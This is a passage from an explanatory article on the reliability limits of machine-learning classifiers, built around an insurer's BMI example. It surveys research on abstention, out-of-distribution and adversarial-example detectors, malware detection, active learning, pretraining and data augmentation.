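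The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical coefficients on any piece. In a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its similarity to training examples, confidence instead evens out across the classes far from the data. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't move away from the data indefinitely. Hein and colleagues still found noise images that networks classified with high confidence, and reduced the problem by training the networks to give low-confidence predictions on such images.

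Adversarial examples are usually close to real images, but they can raise confidence too, because many attacks keep altering the image after the classifier's answer has changed. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how often a classifier was less confident on an attacked image than on a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 37% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 2 out of 255, and only 2.3% when the limit was 8. At that higher limit, a defender who trusted the more confident answer would nearly always have chosen the attacked image.

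Recalibration, which adjusts confidences to match how often the model is right, barely helps with abstention. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain that the usual methods change the confidences but not their order. If the insurer divided every score by 10, the confidence for the 130 cm adult would drop from 99.8% to 65%, but almost everyone near the learned boundary would still be reviewed first. A useful correction has to change the order, for example by using more information about the input or by combining several models.

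### Asking several models, or looking for unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often from different random starts. The inputs on which they disagree are a practical approximation of the region of disagreement, but the ensemble includes only rules that the training procedure tends to find. If the insurer ran the widest-margin procedure ten times on the six people, it would get the same line each time. All ten models would agree everywhere, although 36% of the rectangle is in dispute.

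Neural networks differ more from run to run, but not always enough to show which inputs are in doubt. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that process linked items. The members of an ensemble had different coefficients but computed nearly the same function, and they still agreed on unfamiliar data, where they made more errors. Results are better for image segmentation, which labels each part of an image. In *Lost in the Folds* (2026), ensembles whose members were trained from different random starts identified their own failures better than ensembles whose members were trained on different parts of the data. On unfamiliar data, the two kinds did about equally well.

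Even when an ensemble's members disagree, their disagreement may not be the best signal of which predictions are wrong. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members, with reviewers able to check 10% of the cases. Choosing cases by disagreement found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than choosing those where the averaged prediction was least certain. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction reflects both disagreement between members and uncertainty they all share. The simulation used artificial data, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real ensembles.

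Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs unlike the training data. Many use the classifier's internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can't work reliably, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped, and a standard detector ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from the trained classes in only 54% of comparisons. Larger models, more data and ensembles did not remove the problem.

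Combining detectors helps somewhat. In *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a combination set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 29% of unfamiliar ones on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 38% for a strong single detector. Choosing a detector by its published average score is risky. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 kinds of images, and the one with the best average failed badly on ImageNet.

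### Detectors under an attacker who knows about them

None of these tests involves someone trying to get past the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the attack's objective, weighted by how much evasion matters relative to fooling the classifier. Carlini and Wagner got past ten proposed detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the years since as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them.

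*TriScore* (2026) reports such a test of its own detector, set to flag 5% of ordinary images. The table shows the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector did not flag.

| Network | Attack ignores the detector | Attack takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T was the least safe model in the other test, although it had looked the safest in the ordinary one. The attacker has to choose the weight on evasion carefully, because the attack succeeded only 15% to 24% of the time when that weight was too high.

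*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found a similar result for large changes to images. A detector that measured distance from the training data caught every altered image until the attacker added a small penalty for that distance. The detector then caught none, and at least 99% of the attacks still fooled the classifier.

Evading a detector can make an attack less likely to fool the classifier. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested a detector that checks whether small changes to an image alter the classifier's answer. An attacker who heavily prioritized stability made attacked images look more trustworthy than clean ones, but only 6% to 9% of those attacks still changed the answer. The study did not try stronger attacks of this kind. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports a detector that, on three image collections, misses substantially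 fewer attacks designed to evade detection than older detectors do. However, a version without the "signatures" that guide its training did better on one overall measure, so it isn't clear why the method works.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector of altered inputs that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, without more training data.

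Suppose a detector labels unaltered people correctly and, after a weight change of up to 3 kg, either gives the original label or refuses to give one. Someone who weighed 80 kg arrives at 81.5 kg, and the detector refuses. The new classifier then searches all weights within 1.5 kg of 81.5 kg for one that the detector labels. There must be at least one, because the original 80 kg is in that range. Every weight in the range is within 3 kg of the original, so any label the detector gives there is correct.

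For an image, this search is far too slow to use because it covers an enormous number of possible pictures. But lower bounds on the number of training examples needed, such as those of Schmidt and colleagues, hold regardless of computing time, so they also apply to detectors facing an attacker with twice the reach. A practical detector could still be easier to build than a practical classifier if computing time, rather than data, limits robust classifiers, but Tramèr sees little sign of that.

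The argument can also be used to check published claims. One detector for CIFAR-10 was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against changes of length 2.9, which implies that a classifier could have 75% against changes of length 1.45. The best known classifier had 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. Most had been tested only on attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Mathematically proven results for the two tasks match closely, with a robust accuracy of 39% for a classifier against changes of 4 out of 255 and 37% for a detector against changes of 8 out of 255.

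Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee doesn't contradict this, because Rejectron processes a whole batch of inputs and can reject a suspicious cluster, while Tramèr's detector evaluates each input separately.

### The cost of false alarms

Detector studies often set the detector to flag 5% of ordinary inputs. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. The detector then raises 49,950 false alarms, so even if it catches every attack, 98% of its alarms are false. If the attackers know the detector and do as well as attackers did against TriScore on ResNet-50, it catches at most 40 of the attacks and still raises 49,950 false alarms.

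Someone then has to review the alarms. In the phishing data, Apruzzese and colleagues had to check about 46 uncertain pages for every possible attack they found. Attackers can increase this workload by sending inputs that the classifier is bound to refuse.

Abstention is therefore most practical where a refusal does little harm. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If it makes no prediction, it loses only the time it would have saved. The insurer could do almost as well by calculating the BMI of anyone in the disputed strip. A mail service can send doubtful attachments to a slower, more thorough scanner, though it can't have a person read them all.

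## What narrows the error when more data cannot be had?

The insurer can get a better classifier from the same six people by choosing a better feature, such as BMI alone instead of height and weight. The closest people with different labels have BMIs of 22.2 and 28.1, so the widest-margin threshold is halfway between them, at 25.2. With this threshold, the error region shrinks from 2.0% of the rectangle to 0.7%, and the error at 130 cm falls from 10.25 kg to 0.3 kg.

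### Knowledge in place of examples

With BMI as the feature, an example at one height also helps determine the boundary at every other height. The person who is 180 cm tall and weighs 72 kg has a BMI of 22.2 and is not overweight, so anyone 130 cm tall who weighs up to 37.6 kg is not overweight either. For people 130 cm tall, the BMI thresholds that fit the six examples put the boundary between 37.6 and 47.5 kg, while the straight lines that fit them put it anywhere from below zero to 72 kg.

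The 0.7% is partly luck, because the true mark of 25 is near the middle of the gap. If the mark were equally likely to be anywhere between 22.2 and 28.1, the error region would average 5.7%. The region of disagreement is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on where the true boundary is.

Knowledge weaker than a formula also helps. Suppose the insurer knows only that a heavier or shorter person is never less likely to be overweight. One of the six people is overweight at 170 cm and 88 kg, so anyone who is no taller and no lighter must be overweight too. The table shows how much of the rectangle remains undecided with data from six people under different assumptions.

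| Assumption | Share left undecided | Is the assumption true? |
|---|---|---|
| None | practically 100% | – |
| Being heavier or shorter never removes the label | 50% | yes |
| The boundary is a straight line | 36% | no |
| The boundary is a fixed BMI | 23% | yes |

One-way rules like the one in the second row can stop an attacker who hides bad content among good. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built a detector for Android malware whose score can't fall when someone adds material to an app. They attacked it by inserting up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. With full knowledge of the model, they got 96.5% of detected malware past a version without the rule and none past the version with it.

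The rule also prevents the detector from counting harmless content as evidence that an app is safe. On unattacked apps, the detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed malware and false alarms, dropped from 48.1% to 38.4%, still slightly above the 37.5% of an older, unprotected network. The guarantee covers only additions, so it does not protect against an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features.

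Choosing features that attackers can't easily change is another way to use knowledge. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, picked 40 such features of Windows programs by hand. They trained one neural network on these and another on a standard set of several thousand features, then ran eight kinds of attack on 200 malicious files that each network had detected. The attacks never fooled the first network, but they fooled the second on 18% of the files. The smaller feature set made the network slightly worse at ranking malicious files above harmless ones. It ordered 89.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.6% for the larger set.

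### When the assumed knowledge is wrong

Suppose the insurer misremembers the formula and divides weight by height instead of height squared. A threshold of 0.425 kg per centimetre classifies all six people correctly and matches the true boundary exactly at 170 cm. But it is 7.5 kg too high at 150 cm and 15 kg too low at 200 cm. The error region covers 7.3% of the rectangle, over three times as much as with no formula. More data would hardly help, because no threshold on this ratio brings the error region below 6.8%.

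This floor exists because the false formula puts people with different correct labels into one group and forces the classifier to give them the same answer. The best it can do is choose the more common label in each group. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) turns this into a limit:

accuracy ≤ sum over p of c_p × p

Here c_p is the share of inputs in groups where the most common label makes up a fraction p of the group. If a quarter of inputs are in groups with a single label and the rest are in groups split evenly between two labels, accuracy can't exceed 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. An assumption can also be right for some classes and wrong for others. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives the example of a digit reader that ignores rotation. Ignoring rotation is harmless for a 0 but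 not for a 6, because an upside-down 6 is a 9.

Building a wrong assumption into a malware detector can make it easier to evade. Gimenez and colleagues tested a one-way rule, which assumes that attackers can only increase a feature's value. This assumption is false for the standard feature set, which includes the proportions of different bytes, because an attacker can lower one proportion by adding other bytes. Imposing the rule on a network with these features reduced the share of files that withstood every attack from 82.0% to 71.5%.

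### Choosing which cases to label

If labels are expensive but unlabelled cases are plentiful, the insurer can choose which cases to have labelled. In the one-feature weight task, it can use the attacker's method of repeated halving to find the true boundary, with a doctor's labels instead of the web form's answers. Ten labels chosen this way narrow the 80 kg range to 0.08 kg, while ten randomly chosen people leave an average error of about 4 kg. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that, for a threshold in general, log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels can match m random ones, so 11 can replace 1,024.

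The attacker's queries cost almost nothing, but the insurer has to pay someone who knows the correct label. It also needs to find a person of roughly the right weight for each question.

Halving works only if the first few labels show which side the boundary is on. Suppose the label applies only to weights within an unknown band 0.8 kg wide. Most questions then get the answer "no", which doesn't show whether the band is higher or lower, and finding it takes about 100 random questions on average. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that for such intervals, an expert who can point out a mistake in a proposed rule can be exponentially more useful than one who only labels the cases given.

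Wrong labels are another problem, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If the doctor is wrong 10% of the time, all ten answers are correct only 35% of the time. Asking five doctors each time and taking the majority raises this to 92%, but takes 50 labels. If doctors are right only 51% of the time near the boundary, it takes about 6,800 answers to be 95% sure of a single step. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the exponential advantage can vanish even under fairly mild noise if the labels get less reliable close to the boundary.

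The advantage can also vanish when every label is correct but the classifier can't represent the shape of the true boundary. According to *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021), the number of labels needed then generally grows as 1/ε², where ε is how far the classifier's error may exceed that of the best available rule. Halving ε then takes four times as many labels instead of one additional label. The paper shows that letting the classifier abstain can restore the exponential saving.

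Developers often label the cases the classifier is least certain about. Herzog and colleagues did this with 400 apps a month, about one in twelve. An attacker can exploit this by altering an app until the detector is confident that it is harmless, so that nobody reviews it. The labeled cases also can't serve as a fair test set, because they are harder than average.

### Wider margins and simpler rules

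An insurer that has no knowledge of the problem and cannot choose its cases still has to select one of the many lines that fit. The widest-margin line is a reasonable default. The error region averages about 8% of the rectangle for a fitting line picked at random, with every permitted threshold at 160 and 180 cm equally likely. It is 2.0% for the widest-margin line, although some lines with narrower margins do better.

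Too many features make a small dataset more misleading. Suppose the insurer also records 100 irrelevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether a customer was born on an even date. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the labels of all six people, or their exact opposites, so about three of the 100 would look like perfect predictors. With 60 people, practically none would. Xiong and colleagues list selecting features and reducing their number among the ways to improve robustness, but warn that this can also remove differences that separate the classes.

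A regularisation penalty is less drastic than removing features, and it helps most when a few odd examples would otherwise tilt the boundary. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that, without strong regularisation, networks tend to become more vulnerable as they take more input features. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) recommends such a penalty over adversarial training, which tends to worsen a network's other weaknesses.

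The right penalty strength depends on the data and is hard to choose from a small dataset. If a classifier gets about 90% of cases right, a test on 100 cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect a gain as small as the 0.4 points that a strong penalty gave the digit-reading network in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*. The evidence for regularisation as a defence comes mainly from image benchmarks, which have tens of thousands of examples, so it doesn't establish how much a company with a few hundred would gain.

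### Starting from a pretrained network

A developer with few labelled cases can start from a pretrained network, meaning one that has already learned from other data. The developer then uses the labelled cases to adjust the network's settings rather than find them from scratch. In medical imaging, unlabelled scans are often available for pretraining even when expert labels are scarce.

In *KneePreM*, Wang, Hazan and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on 19,011 unlabelled knee MRI series by hiding 64% of each scan in small blocks and training the network to fill them in. For each task, they then trained networks that differed only in their starting values, including one pretrained to outline organs in abdominal CT scans. The table covers two tasks. The first is detecting meniscus tears and cartilage defects, scored by the chance that the network ranks an affected knee above an unaffected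 one. The second is outlining knee tissues, scored by overlap with an expert's outline.

| Task | Labelled training scans | From scratch | Pretrained on abdominal CT | Pretrained on knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 211 | 0.636 | 0.579 | 0.702 |
| Finding defects | 703 | 0.714 | 0.686 | 0.777 |
| Outlining tissues | 4 | 0.555 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Outlining tissues | 86 | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.842 |

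A network pretrained on knee images and then trained on 211 scans found defects almost as well as one trained on 703 scans without pretraining. A network pretrained on abdominal images found defects less well than one with no pretraining, but it did better at outlining, the task it was originally trained for.

Retinal images gave a similar result for small datasets. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) report that pretrained networks averaged 98.1% accuracy on a dataset of 2,264 photographs, while networks trained from scratch averaged 87.4%. On another task, with 24,000 images, pretraining raised average accuracy by 5.2 points. These averages cover different mixes of network designs, and for the same design the gain on the smaller dataset ranged from about 4 to 20 points. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic because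 they are the best reached on the validation set during training. Networks pretrained on everyday photographs were sufficient for three of the four tasks.

Pretraining on everyday photographs can work worse than training from scratch. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026), a network pretrained on labelled photographs scored 27.1% and failed altogether in some training runs with few labels, while one trained from scratch scored 45.7%. Pretraining on unlabelled embryo images gave the best results whenever labels were limited. *Reliability-Aware Benchmarking of Self-Supervised Learning in Histopathology Under 1-10% Label Regimes* (2026) recommends reporting repeated runs because results with few labels vary so much.

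These medical comparisons measure ordinary accuracy, but pretraining can also make attacks easier. If the starting network is public, the attacker has a copy of much of the finished classifier. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes attacks that use only the public network and still work after a company has adapted it to a task the attacker doesn't know. An earlier defence it cites raised accuracy under such attacks from 35.6% to 62.3%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. The paper's method largely avoids this loss by combining three networks, one of which learns only from unaltered local data.

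### Making new examples from old ones

Data augmentation makes new training examples by changing existing ones in ways that should preserve the label. If the insurer multiplies a person's height by s and their weight by s², their BMI stays the same. The person of 180 cm and 72 kg then becomes one of 130 cm and 37.6 kg, still not overweight. The learned line classifies anyone of that height above 32 kg as overweight, so training on this example would force the line to move. Augmentation provides the same information as the BMI feature, but through examples.

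An altered copy of a training example can keep the original's label only if the change doesn't affect the true class. Adding or removing up to 5 kg would leave the labels of all six people correct, but the same change would make the label wrong for someone close to the boundary. *ADAPT* (2025) tested a method for malware data that replaces some of a program's features with those of other programs. The more features it replaced, the more often a detector changed a classification that had been correct.

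Augmentation is particularly attractive for new malware, of which defenders may have only a few samples. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, simulated this shortage with 57 malware families. For each family, a detector trained on five of its samples and about 44,500 samples of other malware, and was then tested on the family's ten newest samples. Across all families, it recognised 510 of the 570 test samples. Rullo then added 50 synthetic examples for each family in which the detector had missed any. Rullo made these by shifting the detector's internal representations of harmless files in the directions that best distinguish malware, so they were not working programs.

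Detection rose to 558 of 570, but false alarms rose from under 1% of harmless files to between 1% and 8%. Using 500 synthetic examples per family worked about as well as using 50. The location of the examples mattered more than their number. In one family, five altered files from one attack enabled the detector to recognise all ten test samples, while 49 from another attack raised the number recognised only from one to four.

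Pretraining and augmentation also work together. *Image-Based Malware Type Classification on MalNet-Image Tiny* (Abouelkhaire, Yousef and Traoré, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts malware into 43 types using images made from program files. Pretraining on photographs raised the average F1 score from 0.654 to 0.666, and adding two kinds of augmentation raised it to 0.693. The training set had 61,201 images, so these results don't show what either method would do for a small dataset.

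### A classifier that ignores too much

Training a classifier to ignore changes can also make it miss changes that matter. Suppose the insurer adds a person of 170 cm and 71 kg, who is not overweight, and trains the classifier to keep its answer if their weight changes by up to 3 kg. The classifier's threshold at that height must then be at least 74 kg. If the person gains 3 kg, their BMI rises to 25.6, which is overweight, but the classifier still doesn't flag them.

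Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this error with handwritten digits. They tried to turn each digit into a different one while keeping the changes within the limits that robust networks are supposed to tolerate. The automatic part of the attack found the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

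Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the full brightness range, the automatic attack succeeded on 37% of images and the manual one on 88%. All the labellers gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered images, so ordinary disagreement can't explain these figures.

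One network in the test was proven to be at least 87% accurate against changes of this size. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, agreement with the labellers fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter the true label.

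More robust networks generally did worse on these images. On the automatically altered digits that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time, while one robust network agreed 8% of the time. Even training against changes of less than 0.1 made the problem worse. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced it, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

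A smaller limit would not fully solve this, because whether a change of a given size alters the correct label depends on where it is made. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a measure of distance that always matches the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task. Their experiments used digits because no other image task had networks that withstood such large changes. The effect may be weaker for photographs, where the usual limits are much smaller, though a small change can still hide or replace a small object.

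### Safeguards around the classifier

The insurer can also make errors harder to exploit without changing the classifier. It could compare each customer's weight with a doctor's record from the previous year. The man of 185 cm who slimmed from 88 to 86.9 kg would then stand out as a borderline case. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but the figure stays at 10% if the same trick works on both. An additional check takes time and raises more false alarms. Two checks that each flag 5% of honest customers can flag almost 10% between them. The doctor's record may also be out of date, or the man may have slimmed before that visit too.

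Query limits slow the search for the boundary, but an attacker who knows the correct rule needs few queries. The man knows that the insurer flags him at 88 kg and that he stops being overweight at 85.6 kg. He only has to search the 2.4 kg between them, and three queries narrow that range to 0.3 kg. Friends can share their results, and an attacker with a good substitute model may need only one attempt. Query limits also inconvenience honest customers who mistype their weight. They work better against attacks on images, especially if the service links accounts that belong to the same person, because those attacks often take hundreds or thousands of queries.

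Human review makes sense when

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of a review

If a wrong price costs the insurer $500 and a review costs $5, the insurer should review any case with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the classifier uses BMI as its feature, the insurer could review everyone with a BMI between 22.2 and 28.1, but that is 23% of the rectangle. Under attack, the chance of an error can be high even where the classifier's confidence is high, so some reviews should be random. If the insurer reviews 1% of accepted customers at random, it has a 63% chance of catching a trick used 100 times and a 95% chance after 300 uses, but only a 1% chance of catching a trick used once. The reviewer must also check each case against the correct rule.

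The insurer can search for errors before any attack. Random changes miss most errors in classifiers with many features, so the search should follow the gradient or use queries, as an attacker would. The insurer can also look for cases that two rules classify differently even though both fit the same data. The insurer's line and the line weight = 0.875 × height − 75.8 classify the person of 150 cm and 54 kg differently, so labelling that case would reveal the insurer's mistake. Such testing takes expertise, computing time and correct labels, and it can't prove that no errors remain. Gimenez and colleagues, for example, allowed each attack 60 seconds per file, but a real attacker can take longer or try a method that nobody has tested.
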